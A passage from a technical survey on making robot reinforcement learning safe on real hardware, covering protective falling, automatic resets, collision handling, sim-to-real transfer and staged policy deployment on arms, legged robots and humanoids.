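| Learned danger estimate with a recovery policy | Examples of violations | Fewer violations, but the critic can miss danger or be too cautious | Surgical arm, three runs per method |
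| Hand-written limits with a recovery policy | Warning signs, and a controller that can save the robot | Frequent takeovers and few falls | Four-legged robot, with 0, 0 and 4 falls |
| Barrier filter | Position of the boundary, delay and speed of response | Protection from the first command, if that knowledge is correct | Drone and four-legged robot avoiding obstacles, but not learning |

For an arm in a workspace that engineers have measured, a barrier filter is the most convincing protection for the first hour of practice, because it doesn't have to learn from collisions. For a walking robot, it is much harder to specify exactly which movements will end in a fall, and there is better evidence for a tested recovery controller. A learned danger estimate makes most sense for hazards that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to express as a distance, such as a stack of blocks about to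 topple. Limits on average cost are better suited to simulation, or to effects that a real robot can tolerate in small amounts, such as heat and wear.

### Falling with less damage

Even a good recovery policy can't prevent every fall, but a humanoid can still control how it lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a protective policy for the Unitree G1 that takes over once a fall is inevitable. A small neural network monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements 50 times a second and gives about 0.4 seconds of warning before impact.

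The network wrongly classified 0.06% of stable states as falls. If these errors were evenly spread, a false alarm would occur about every half minute, and each would throw a stable robot to the ground. The simulated test data contained many deliberate disturbances, so ordinary walking should cause fewer false alarms. None occurred during push tests on the real robot.

The protective policy was trained in simulation with a reward that penalises impact forces, overloaded joints and excessive motor torque. Contact on the head or hands counts 1,000 times as much as the same force on the shins or shoulders, and contact on the torso, thighs or elbows counts half as much. The robot learned to pull in its legs and lower its pelvis first, to brace with its elbows and to turn its hands away from the ground.

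Meng and colleagues report that, in simulation, peak contact forces were 68.3% lower and joint torques 78.4% lower than for a robot that keeps trying to walk while it falls. That is a weak comparison. A fairer one is damping mode, in which the joints only resist movement. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published measurements.

| Measurement | Setting | Damping mode | *SafeFall* | Reduction |
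|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force | Simulation | 3,138 N | 1,279 N | 59% |
| Peak joint torque | Simulation | 304 N·m | 132 N·m | 57% |
| Peak impulse (force added up over 100 ms) | Real robot | 367.1 N·s | 286.1 N·s | 22% |

The measured reduction of 22% is the most trustworthy of these numbers, but it is a reduction in impulse, and a long, soft impact can have the same impulse as a short, violent one with a higher peak force. In simulation, the head or hands touched the ground in 0.7% of falls, compared with 56% in damping mode. This difference may matter more for repair costs than the average force.

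Going limp is a poor alternative. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for the same type of robot to fall and found that switching off the motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. Copying how people fall isn't ideal either. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a person may sacrifice an arm to protect the head, and the arm heals. A robot with a broken wrist, however, stops working until someone repairs it.

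Padding can absorb some of the remaining energy. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined soft protectors with a policy that turns the robot so the padded parts land first. The robot fell repeatedly without structural damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way of falling, so the researchers trained the policy to imitate example motions.

It is less clear how well protective falling would work for a robot that is still learning to walk. When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, the protective policy still halved the peak contact force in simulation, but they had to retrain the network that predicts falls. A robot's gait keeps changing as it learns, so its fall detector would need regular updates or training on many gaits. *SafeFall* is also reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls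 on stairs and ledges often do the most damage.

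## Resetting the robot and the scene without people

A robot that falls gently must still get up before the next episode, and an arm that stops before breaking anything may still have to free a plug wedged in the socket. Automatic resets save labour and can also prevent damage, because an unattended robot in a bad state keeps acting. For example, a policy that has learned only to walk may drive an overturned robot's legs against the floor for hours.

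The reset can also cause damage. It often moves the robot further than the task does, starts from a position nobody planned for, and may involve pulling out a jammed part. Ibarz and colleagues point out that resetting can be as hard as the task or harder. For example, a robot learning to screw a cap onto a bottle has to unscrew it before trying again. The force limits and collision checks used during practice therefore need to stay on during resets.

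### People, bins and scripts

The easiest reset method to set up is having a person put everything back. That person may also notice a loose cable or a cracked part, but can't keep resetting things for long. Ibarz and colleagues describe one experiment in which someone kept returning a hockey puck to the robot, and another in which someone moved a legged robot back whenever it reached the end of a 5-metre workspace. Both experiments stopped because the people doing the resets began to feel back pain, after each had produced only a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials.

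A scene that resets itself costs little more to build. In a bin with tilted edges, objects that the robot drops or pushes away stay within reach, and some projects have collected millions of trials with such bins. But this works only for tasks such as grasping and pushing, where the robot can start from almost any arrangement of objects.

A scripted reset is a fixed sequence of movements that an engineer writes in advance. In the shape-sorting experiment that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the robot held the cube in its left arm and learned to insert the block with its right. The left arm could move the cube to an exact new position for each attempt. A script works well when the engineer knows what state the robot will be in, as here, but it can't handle a failure nobody foresaw.

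Liu and colleagues wrote a script for one common failure, an arm that gets stuck against an object. Their software tracks the point on the demonstrated path that is closest to the hand. If this point moves less than 5 mm in 20 steps while the hand is near the object, the software treats the arm as stuck. A motion planner then moves the arm back to a safe point, and the arm replays the demonstrated approach until it is in stable contact again. Backing away relieves the pressure, but if a plug has twisted in the gripper, the replay will push it crookedly into the socket. A person also still had to label the successful attempts during training.

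### Learning to undo the task

A robot can also learn to do its own resets. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy practises the task, and the reset policy earns rewards for returning the robot and the scene to the starting state.

The reset policy also decides how far the forward policy may go. Before the robot carries out an action a in state s, the program estimates Q_reset(s, a), the long-term reward that the reset policy could still earn afterwards. If

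Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort. The robot therefore explores only where it expects to be able to return from, and this region grows as the reset policy improves.

In most of the experiments, the reset reward was between 0 and 1 per step and γ was 0.99, so Q_reset stayed below 100. Suppose the robot earned nothing on the way back and 1 per step after arriving. If it was sure to get back in k steps, Q_reset would be 100 × 0.99ᵏ. A threshold of 80 would then allow the robot to be up to 22 steps from the start, and a threshold of 10 would allow 229. However, Q_reset would also be 80 if the robot had an 80% chance of getting back immediately and a 20% chance of never getting back. Comparing Q_reset with a threshold therefore can't separate a slow return from an unlikely one, although the unlikely one is more dangerous.

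These estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so the program trained 20 networks to make them and normally aborted if any estimate fell below the threshold. With a single network, the robot failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets (resets with outside help). The program requested a hard reset only after the reset policy had failed a set number of times in a row.

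On the pushing task, the method needed 64% fewer hard resets than ordinary training when it allowed one reset attempt. Allowing four attempts cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but the final reward fell by up to a quarter. On a task where a runner could fall off a cliff, extra attempts reduced hard resets almost to zero without lowering the reward.

All these experiments took place in simulation, where a failed reset attempt only uses computing time. A real robot might push against whatever trapped it for four attempts. Like *Recovery RL*, the method has to learn from failures first. It also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Ibarz and colleagues add that the method assumes a single starting state that the robot can reach from most others. A self-driving car, for instance,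 can't safely reverse to where it began.

Later hardware experiments tested parts of this idea. The takeovers on *Recovery RL*'s surgical arm were similar, but they depended on predicted collisions rather than on whether the arm could return. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, replaced the reset policy with a perturbation controller, which learns to put the scene into states the robot has rarely visited. A three-fingered hand alternated between this controller and the task policy overnight, with nobody present, and learned to turn a valve and to sort beads to either side.

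Without resets, a robot can get stuck in one state for a long time, or complete the task once and then stay at the goal, where it keeps earning rewards but learns nothing about other starting positions. The perturbation controller solves both problems by moving the robot to unfamiliar states. But novelty is a poor guide to safety, since a robot may have rarely visited a state because it is hard to leave. This risk was low with the valve and the beads, and the workspace was small.

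### Tasks that undo one another

When a robot has several skills to learn, practising one can prepare the scene for another. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* with Minitaur, the small four-legged robot. It learned one policy for walking forwards and another for walking backwards. Before each attempt, the program located the centre of the training area and chose the policy that should move the robot towards it. Alternating the two policies would have failed, because one may improve faster than the other and carry the robot out of the area.

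The skills don't have to be good for this to work. After 10 to 20 attempts, the robot usually moved at least a centimetre in the intended direction, which was enough to begin with. In simulation, a robot that chose its direction this way left the area 5 to 10% as often as it did with a single task.

A robot that has fallen over must stand up before it can walk back. Ha and colleagues wrote a separate controller to make Minitaur stand up. Standing up took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking. They also limited the body's tilt with an adjustable penalty, which in simulation reduced falls during training from over 100 to about 40. The stand-up controller was fairly easy to write because Minitaur has a simple shape, but writing one for a humanoid would be much harder.

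*Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to a four-fingered hand on a robot arm. The main task was to turn a three-pronged object to a requested angle while holding it in the palm. Early in training, the hand often dropped the object, so the robot also learned to push it to the centre of the table, lift it and flip the hand over.

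The robot chooses its next skill using a few hand-written rules, so that after each failure it practises an earlier skill. If the object is more than 15 cm high, the robot practises turning it when the palm faces up and flipping the hand when it doesn't. If the object is on the table, the robot practises lifting it when it is near the centre and centring it when it isn't. If centring has just failed, the robot tries a perturbation instead of repeating the same push.

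The table compares the amount of human help on the real robots.

| Practice | Training time | Human resets |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground, 5 × 2 m | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Walking on a soft mattress, 1.85 × 1.3 m | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Walking on doormats, 2.4 × 2.4 m | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Turning an object in the hand | About 60 hours | 0 |
| Inserting a pipe into a wall fitting | About 25 hours | 0 |

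On flat ground, this is a large improvement over an earlier walking method, which needed more than a hundred manual resets. On the mattress and doormats, someone still had to step in about every 9 to 17 minutes. Ha and colleagues attribute this largely to the smaller training areas, so a larger floor may be one of the cheapest ways to reduce resets.

The hand's final success rates were about 70% for turning the object and over 60% for inserting the pipe. In simulation, earlier methods, including one with a single reset policy, never reached the later skills in comparable sequences. However, an engineer had to write the rules, and the hand experiment used a motion-capture system to track the object. The robot was also unusually sturdy. Gupta and colleagues say the hand can run for more than 100 hours on tasks with a lot of contact without breaking. They split pipe insertion into an approach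 and a final push to reduce collisions, but the zeros in the table are counts of human help and don't show how often hard impacts occurred.

### Supports, tethers and helper robots

Physical supports generally cost more because they add equipment, but they can protect a robot before it has learned anything. A gantry is an overhead frame with a rope or harness that catches a walking robot before it hits the floor. A winch can then lift the robot back onto its feet.

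The rope needs some slack, because a tight rope carries part of the robot's weight and the policy may learn to depend on that support. Too much slack makes the robot stop harder when it falls. If a robot of mass m drops a distance h before the rope tightens and then stops over a distance d, the average force on it is mg(1 + h/d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 30 kg robot that drops 10 cm and stops over 5 cm, this is about 880 newtons, three times its weight. A stretchier rope with less slack would reduce the force, and the harness should attach to a part of the frame that can withstand it.

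Minitaur often got tangled in its power and data cables when it walked and turned. Ha and colleagues hung the cables from a 1.2-metre rod, 2.5 metres above the floor, with a hinge at one end so that the other end could follow the robot.

A second machine can also do the reset. Ha and colleagues mention robotic arms and simpler devices that returned lightweight legged robots to their starting positions. Gupta and colleagues mention a scripted second arm that put dropped objects back into a robot hand. An arm could also hold a walking robot's tether and catch it during a fall. But the arm would have to be strong enough to stop the fall without hitting the robot, and the laboratory would have a second machine to repair.

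### Resets written by coding agents

Writing a reset for every new task takes a lot of engineering. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this work to coding agents, which combined existing software for vision and movement into complete reset programs. In their clearest example, a two-armed robot learns to insert a graphics card (GPU) into its slot on a computer's motherboard.

After an attempt, the card may be in the slot, so the robot has to pull it out without damaging either. The program first locates the motherboard and slot using SAM3, a model that finds objects in an image from a text description. It then combines the image with depth measurements to estimate the parts' positions and orientations as three-dimensional boxes. A gripper closes on the card, and the program reads the gripper's motor torque to check that the hold is firm, because a camera may not show that the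 card is slipping.

The robot then pulls out the card and carries it to a waiting position, passing it from one arm to the other on the way. The motion planner cuRobo calculates a path that avoids collisions. The agents also wrote checks that detect failed steps and retry them. The program can vary the starting positions between episodes so that the policy doesn't learn only one arrangement.

Xiao and colleagues also limit the gripper's force, so that a bad contact should end in a stall instead of a damaging push. This makes the card more likely to slip in the fingers than to bend when it meets the slot at an angle. The limit doesn't cover the arm's other joints, which follow target positions, so an elbow that hits the frame could still push hard.

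The resets bring the robot straight to the start of the hardest part of the task, such as holding the card just above the slot. Skipping the long approach saves time, but the robot then makes more contacts per hour at the slot, where the fragile parts are. A laboratory that uses these resets should expect to replace connectors more often.

People reviewed the reset programs while the agents were developing them, and the programs stayed fixed once policy training began. The policies trained with ENPIRE's resets reached high success rates, which suggests that the resets were reliable enough for training. But these rates don't measure how often a reset dropped a card or strained a slot.

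### When the software misjudges a reset

All automatic resets require a way to check whether they worked. In simulation, a program can read the exact state and compare it with the starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues identify checking a reset as a new problem for real robots, which have to infer the state from noisy sensors.

A false success is usually the more dangerous error. If the software wrongly classifies the slot as empty, the robot may try to push one card in on top of another. Suppose 5% of resets fail and the check misses one in ten of these failures. Five of every 1,000 episodes would then begin in the wrong state, and a robot running around the clock might complete 1,000 episodes within days. A false failure makes the robot repeat a reset unnecessarily, which adds wear.

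Combining different sensors reduces both errors. ENPIRE's agents judged whether a robot had inserted a pin by combining the camera image with the hand's height and an estimate of the contact force. They checked whether a zip tie was fastened by requiring two camera views to agree, which prevents some false successes. Two cameras can still fail together if the light changes, so a force or position reading is a better second check where the task allows one. When the checks disagree, the safest response is for the robot to stop and call a person.

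### States that can't be undone

The robot can't undo some failures, such as an object falling off the table, a spilled liquid or a broken plug. ENPIRE's robots also learned to cut zip ties, and although a program can put the scissors back, it can't rejoin a cut tie.

These states are hard to recognise. Ibarz and colleagues ask how a robot could tell from an image that an object has fallen out of its bin. *Leave no Trace* instead treats repeated failure to reset as a sign of such a state. This is reasonable but imperfect, because the reset policy may not be good enough yet. The number of attempts it allows should therefore depend on the likely damage. For example, four attempts may be harmless when the robot is reaching for a block at the edge of a table but harmful when it is pulling out a jammed connector.

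Prevention is usually easier. For example, a laboratory can have the robot practise pouring with beads instead of liquid. If a task uses up its material, another robot could bring more, but Ibarz and colleagues warn that this may be much harder than the task the first robot is learning.

A mobile robot far from its operators may have no reset. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, studied a six-legged robot that had to relearn to walk after losing a leg or suffering other damage. Trying a forward gait in front of a wall could damage the robot further. Their method first builds a collection of movements in a simulation of the intact robot. After each short trial on the damaged robot, it updates its predictions of where each movement will take the robot. A planner then chooses the next trial based on the target,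 the obstacles and the uncertainty of the predictions.

Without human help, the real robot recovered most of its ability to walk. This is a good model for learning outside a laboratory because the robot chooses what to try based on what it might hit. However, the method assumes that the obstacles' locations are already known, which is often untrue in a damaged building.

### Whether every collision needs a reset

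Most learning software for robot navigation ends the episode and resets the scene after any collision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, argue that this wastes useful practice, because the reset takes the robot out of a narrow passage as soon as it makes a mistake there. They instead let the robot continue from where it hit the obstacle, and reset only after a fixed number of collisions, K.

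The collision still counts as a failure in the learning calculation. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as

r + γ(1 − d)V

where r is the immediate reward, V is the estimated value of the next state and d is 1 if the attempt has ended. Wang and colleagues set d to 1 after every collision, even when the robot keeps moving, so later successes can't make up for the penalty. Ha and colleagues do the reverse when Minitaur gets too close to the edge of its training area. The program stops the attempt but keeps the future rewards in the calculation, because running out of floor isn't the policy's mistake. The decision to reset a robot is thus separate from the decision to count an attempt as failed.

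In simulation, a limit of K = 2 reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps than resetting after every collision. At the end of training, its success rate in an unfamiliar environment was 80%, compared with 74% for the standard method. Larger limits worked less well, and K = 50 was worse than the standard method throughout training because the robot spent too much time repeating almost the same collision. In a version that discards repetitive collisions from the training data, the number of collisions rose from 231 at K = 2 to 5,587 at K = 50.

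Wang and colleagues trained their policies entirely in simulation, where collisions do no damage, and then tested the finished policies on two wheeled robots and one four-legged robot. The simulated robots could move at up to 0.5 metres per second. The impact formula used earlier for arms gives a peak force of about 270 newtons for a 10 kg robot hitting a surface with a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre at that speed. A slow robot with a soft bumper could probably tolerate one extra collision per episode, which might avoid a long drive back to the start. For a robot with an exposed camera or fragile legs, a better rule would be to continue only after a light contact, and to back away and check for damage after a hard one.

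## Moving risky practice into simulation

A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, so a laboratory can train a policy there before running it on a physical robot, an approach called sim-to-real transfer. This spares the robot the erratic early phase of learning, but the policy is fitted to a simulated robot that differs slightly from the real one.

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the gap as the mismatch between two predictions of the next state:

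x_sim(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e) and x_real(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state, u is the command, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the robot's mass. Small mismatches add up because each step starts from the result of the last. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recorded a humanoid's movements in one simulator and replayed the same commands in another. Its body parts were on average 20 mm out of place after a quarter of a second and 81 mm after a full second.

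### Early results

Google's QT-Opt robots learned to grasp from 580,000 real attempts. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018) moved most of that practice into a simulator. It used domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics or images during training so that the policy tolerates modelling errors. The simulator varied mainly textures and lighting.

They also trained a second network to turn these scrambled images into plain ones, with uniform colours for the arm, tray and background. It learned only from simulated images, but it could also convert a real camera image into a plain one. The grasping policy received both the original image and the plain one.

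| Training in simulation | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | After 5,000 real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Randomized images (three levels) | 98% | 33–37% | 77–85% |
| Randomized images converted to plain ones | 99% | 70% | 91% |

The policy trained on 580,000 real grasps succeeded 87% of the time before its own final round of practice. At a 70% success rate, a robot would fail about 1,500 times in 5,000 grasps even if the policy never improved, which is roughly 1% of the failures in QT-Opt's scripted phase. The conversion network introduced a problem, because errors in its images made it hard to see whether the gripper was empty, and the robot rarely reopened it to try again. The robot regained this ability with real practice.

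James and colleagues were mainly closing the visual gap between simulation and reality. Ibarz and colleagues traced most of the gap for Google's legged robots to motor behaviour and delay. A laboratory therefore has to find out which simulation errors matter for its own robot before deciding what to model carefully.

### Modelling the robot, its motors and its delays

Engineers usually start from a design file with the robot's masses, lengths, joint limits and collision shapes. They should then move each joint separately to check its direction. If an axis is reversed, the controller pushes the joint away from its target and into its end stop.

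*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA workflow for humanoids in which a researcher checks the simulated joints by moving them with sliders. A mirrored copy of the robot makes sign errors between left and right easy to spot, and another display shows how each part of the reward responds. Zhao and colleagues write that researchers often discover reversed joints and faulty rewards only after an expensive training run.

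Measuring the motors comes next. Software moves each real joint slowly and then faster, while recording the commands, positions and motor currents. A fitting program then searches for the simulator settings θ that minimise

Σ |x_real(t) − x_sim(t; θ)|²

This is called system identification, and it can correct only the settings that the engineer includes. In their test between two simulators, Gao and colleagues adjusted the robot's centre of mass, its torso mass and the controller gains of all 23 joints, but the error after one second fell only from 81 to 78 mm.

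Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin nevertheless considers system identification the most important part of transfer, and in a webinar for Humanoid blames most failures on poor measurement of the robot. This is a practitioner's judgement, and it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because an accurate motor model needs more than a few adjusted masses and gains. One way to build such a model is to use an actuator network, a neural network that learns the motor's response from recorded data.

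The gap between simulation and reality also depends on the type of robot. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, Singh, Xie and colleagues attribute the large gap for life-sized humanoids to their size, heavy limbs and high gear ratios.

Delay needs its own measurement, for example by sending a sudden command and timing the first recorded movement. Suppose a policy corrects a joint's deviation x like a spring with stiffness K and damping D. With a short delay δ, the spring responds to the earlier position, which is roughly x − δv, where v is the joint's speed. The correcting torque is then about

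−K(x − δv) − Dv = −Kx − (D − Kδ)v

The delay therefore subtracts Kδ from the damping. (This leaves out the smaller effect of delay on the damping term itself.) If K is 100 newton-metres per radian and D is 3 newton-metre-seconds per radian, a delay of 10 milliseconds removes a third of the damping, and 30 milliseconds removes all of it. A policy that holds a joint still in a simulator without delay could then make the real joint shake continuously.

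The stiffness of the low-level controller affects both learning and damage. Morgenstein suggests choosing

K = T_max / (q_max − q_min)

where T_max is the joint's torque limit and the denominator is its range of motion. A joint with a limit of 60 newton-metres and a range of 2 radians would get a stiffness of 30. Even a command to cross the whole range would then ask for no more than the limit. Morgenstein sets the damping to about a twentieth of the stiffness.

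High stiffness makes early exploration jerky in the same way as badly scaled commands. If one standard deviation of the policy's random output corresponds to four times the torque limit, about 80% of the commands hit the limit, compared with only about 5% if it corresponds to half the limit. Some robots can't follow commands accurately at low stiffness, though. For these, Morgenstein recommends training a policy at low stiffness first and then teaching a second policy to reproduce its movements with a stiffer controller.

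### Randomizing what remains uncertain

Some quantities stay uncertain after measurement, and others, such as the friction of the floor, change from place to place. The program draws new settings e from a chosen range during training and looks for the policy that maximises

E_e[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the average also covers the different settings. AGILE randomizes masses, contact properties and actuator delays, adds sensor noise and pushes the robot.

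Varying the simulator's settings over too wide a range makes the policy too cautious. Suppose a jump needs 90% of the motors' nominal strength, and the simulator draws their strength uniformly between 80% and 120%. The jump then fails in a quarter of episodes. If a successful jump scores 1 point and a fall scores −4, jumping averages −0.25 points, so the policy learns to stay on the ground. If measurements justify narrowing the range to between 95% and 105%, the jump always succeeds in simulation.

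Gao and colleagues warn that randomization can sacrifice agility in this way, and Morgenstein advises using less of it than one might expect. Engineers can use good measurements to determine how much randomization is necessary.

A policy can also adapt to conditions it can't observe directly. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common approach with two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains with information only the simulator can supply, such as the exact friction and terrain. The student learns to match the teacher using a history of readings from the real robot's sensors. If a foot slips more than expected, for example, the student can respond to the low friction without measuring it.

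### Training and testing before the robot moves

AGILE can hold the simulated robot upright early in training with a "virtual harness" of spring-like forces. The forces then fade, so the policy can't come to depend on them as it might on a tight physical rope.

A badly designed reward can encourage falls, just as it can encourage force stops. To prevent this, AGILE replaces the final reward r_T with

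r_T + γV(x_T) − σ

when the robot falls. V(x_T) is the estimated value of carrying on from the final state, and σ is a fixed penalty. Falling is therefore always worse than continuing by the same amount, even when the expected future reward is negative.

After training, engineers should test the policy in simulated conditions it wasn't trained on. They can lengthen the delay, weaken a motor or lower the friction, changing one setting at a time until the robot falls. This can reveal weaknesses that the average score may not show. For instance, a policy that fails when the delay is 5 milliseconds longer than the measured value isn't ready for hardware, where delays vary.

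Zhao and colleagues also give every version of a policy the same scripted commands, such as a gradual increase in speed. Their software measures each joint's acceleration, its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and how often the joint exceeds its limits. A policy that follows a speed command perfectly can still fail this test if it makes the robot's ankles shake.

AGILE then runs the policy in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training. This is useful because a policy's accuracy can depend partly on the details of the training simulator. That evidently happened with Gao and colleagues' policies, which followed difficult movements with an average error of 116 mm in the training simulator, 148 mm in a second one and 175 mm in a third.

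A policy that completes 1,000 independent trials without a fall has a true failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This applies only to the simulated conditions tested. More trials without a fall would lower this limit, but they wouldn't reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out.

Engineers can also introduce errors when they move the policy to the robot's computer. Swapping two joints in a list could make a robot kick itself on the first command. AGILE exports each policy with a file that records the joint names, the order of the sensor readings and the scaling of the commands. MuJoCo and the real robot use the same file, so the simulated test also checks these settings.

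Zhao and colleagues transferred policies for five kinds of task to two types of humanoid, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. This is good evidence that the workflow works as a whole, but weaker evidence about damage, because a policy can transfer well and still wear out a gearbox.

### Releasing the policy in stages

Even after a policy passes these tests, the robot should reach full power gradually. The stages below are based on mechanics and ordinary engineering caution, not on a controlled experiment.

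| Stage | What to check | When to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended, with the feet off the floor | Joint order and direction, sensor signs, delay and every shutdown limit | A joint moves the wrong way or responds differently from a simulation of the suspended robot |
| Low gain, with a slack harness | Smooth commands and a soft response to a push | The joints buzz or oscillate |
| Low speed, still with a harness | Torques, foot impacts and temperatures | Readings leave the range seen in simulation |
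| Full task, first briefly and then for longer | Whether temperatures level off, and any loose screws or new play in the gears | Heat keeps rising, or the same movement becomes noisier or less accurate |

A walking policy may thrash a suspended robot's legs because it has never trained without a floor. The engineer should therefore simulate the suspended robot too and compare its response with the real robot's. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) go further and use a robot arm to actively support a humanoid while it learns on hardware. They note that training directly on hardware remains rare for humanoids.

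A robot whose policy was trained with stiff joints may fall in the low-gain stage because its controller is softer, even if nothing is wrong. Engineers can include softer settings in the training range or check the joints at this stage with a simple standing script. Lower speed is easier to justify, since halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision by three quarters.

The shutdown limits should run in the low-level controller, where a faulty policy can't override them. They should cover position, speed, torque, temperature, body tilt and loss of communication. An engineer can trigger each one deliberately while the robot is suspended.

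Simulation can help set temporary torque limits. If the knee never needed more than 60 newton-metres during simulated slow walking, a limit of 70 would stop a robot with much stronger motors at an early sign of trouble. But cutting the power makes a standing humanoid collapse, so the harness should stay on until the robot can stop safely, for example by lowering itself in a controlled way.

### How Atlas learned to carry a fridge

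In 2026, Boston Dynamics used this kind of process to teach Atlas, its 90 kg humanoid, to squat, lift a mini-fridge and carry it. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, who work on the robot, write that the team began with a simple animation of the movement. The reward encouraged Atlas to follow the animation and keep the fridge in position while simulated pushes disturbed both the robot and the fridge. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours before the team tested the policy on the real robot and used the results to improve the training.

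The simulator varied the fridge's weight, the floor's friction and the strength of the motors. Atlas had to infer the load from its own joints and body movements. It trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg) but moved a loaded fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kg), with contents that shifted as it moved. This suggests that the policy learned to adapt rather than memorise a weight. The result doesn't establish a safe load limit, which would require repeated trials at each weight.

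Atlas's hardware is also easier to simulate than most. Its body uses only two types of actuator, both rotary, so engineers have fewer kinds of motor to measure. No cables cross the joints, which removes a major cause of actuator failures, and engineers can remove a damaged arm or leg within minutes.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that behaviour that looks good in simulation generally looks good on the robot. They still describe Boston Dynamics' approach as "build it, break it, fix it", and they don't say how much broke. A small gap between simulation and reality makes physical testing less wasteful, but the company clearly doesn't treat simulation as a replacement for physical tests.

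### What simulators leave out

Most robot simulators calculate how rigid bodies move and touch. They often omit the slower processes that wear out or overload a real robot, and training does not teach a policy to avoid damage that never affects its reward.

Heat is a good example. A motor's electrical heating grows with the square of its current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. Adding a temperature calculation to the simulator may not be enough, because training episodes are short. AGILE's walking episodes last 30 seconds, and its motion-imitation episodes last 8 seconds. If a motor takes ten minutes to get 63% of the way to its final temperature, a 30-second episode covers only 5% of the rise. Some episodes would need to start with hot motors for the policy to learn to avoid overheating them.

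*Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the example of an ankle bushing that has lost 0.2 mm after 1,200 hours of use. Randomizing the joint's looseness in simulation can teach the policy to walk with a worn ankle, but not to wear the ankle more slowly, because the simulated wear doesn't depend on how the policy walks.

In simulation, rapid torque reversals do no harm if the gears have no backlash, and structural loads do none if the links are perfectly rigid and unbreakable. Such a model also makes it hard to reproduce the overloading of a humanoid's joints at the ends of their travel. Engineers can add penalties for torque reversals and for forces at the end stops. These penalties only approximate the damage, but they steer training toward policies that avoid it.

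Training also favors behaviors that the simulator mistakenly rates too highly. Ibarz and colleagues observed this when a planning program exploited errors in a learned model of the world. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose 1,000 ways of walking are equally good in reality, but the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The one with the highest score will appear about 16 points better than it is, and this error grows as the search covers more ways of walking.

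Domain randomization makes it harder for a robot to learn tricks that exploit a simulator's errors, because a trick has to work under many settings to keep earning rewards. Testing in a second simulator can expose tricks that depend on how the first one calculates contact. Neither method helps if all the simulated versions leave out the same thing, such as heat.

### Correcting the simulator can break the robot

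Gao and colleagues tried to close the gap using data from a real Unitree G1. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate athletic human movements, including jumps and kicks. They ran these policies on the robot, recorded the results and trained a second policy to correct the simulator. The corrected simulator calculates

s(t+1) = f_sim(s(t), a(t) + Δ(s(t), a(t)))

where s is the robot's state, a is the command and Δ is the learned correction. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so that the robot can jump in simulation but not in reality. The correction weakens the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too. The original policy then trains again in this more realistic simulator and runs on the robot without the correction.

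During data collection, the vigorous movements quickly overheated the joint motors, and two G1 robots broke even though their policies had already trained in simulation. A policy that can perform a jump can therefore still break the robot by repeating the jump.

Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. After the failures, the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, which have a linkage that is hard to model. On the real robot, the average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing movement that wasn't in the data. The comparison covers only two movements, but the second result suggests that the correction can also reduce error on movements outside the data.

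The correction doesn't take temperature as an input, so the policy can't learn from it to rest a hot motor. A laboratory that copies this method should set a temperature limit and schedule cooling breaks before it starts recording. It should also begin with the joints that have the largest errors, which may make the most strenuous recordings unnecessary.

### Practising inside a learned video model

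When a task is hard to describe with conventional physics, a learned video model can instead predict what the camera will show after each command. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model to avoid obstacles without hitting real ones during training.

The VLA proposes eight commands at a time, and the video model predicts the next eight frames. One network estimates from the frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. Training increases success while an adjustable penalty keeps the predicted contact below a limit. For each group of four tasks, the models learned from 1,500 recordings, half of which included a collision. The recordings came from a conventional physics simulator, so the method still relied on one for its examples of danger.

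In simulation, *SafeDojo* completed the task without a collision in 53% of attempts, compared with 45% for the best alternative. With obstacles in new positions, both did so in just under 50%. The researchers then tested five tasks on real arms, with a box in the way and ten trials per task. They adapted the system with 50 collision-free demonstrations for each task.

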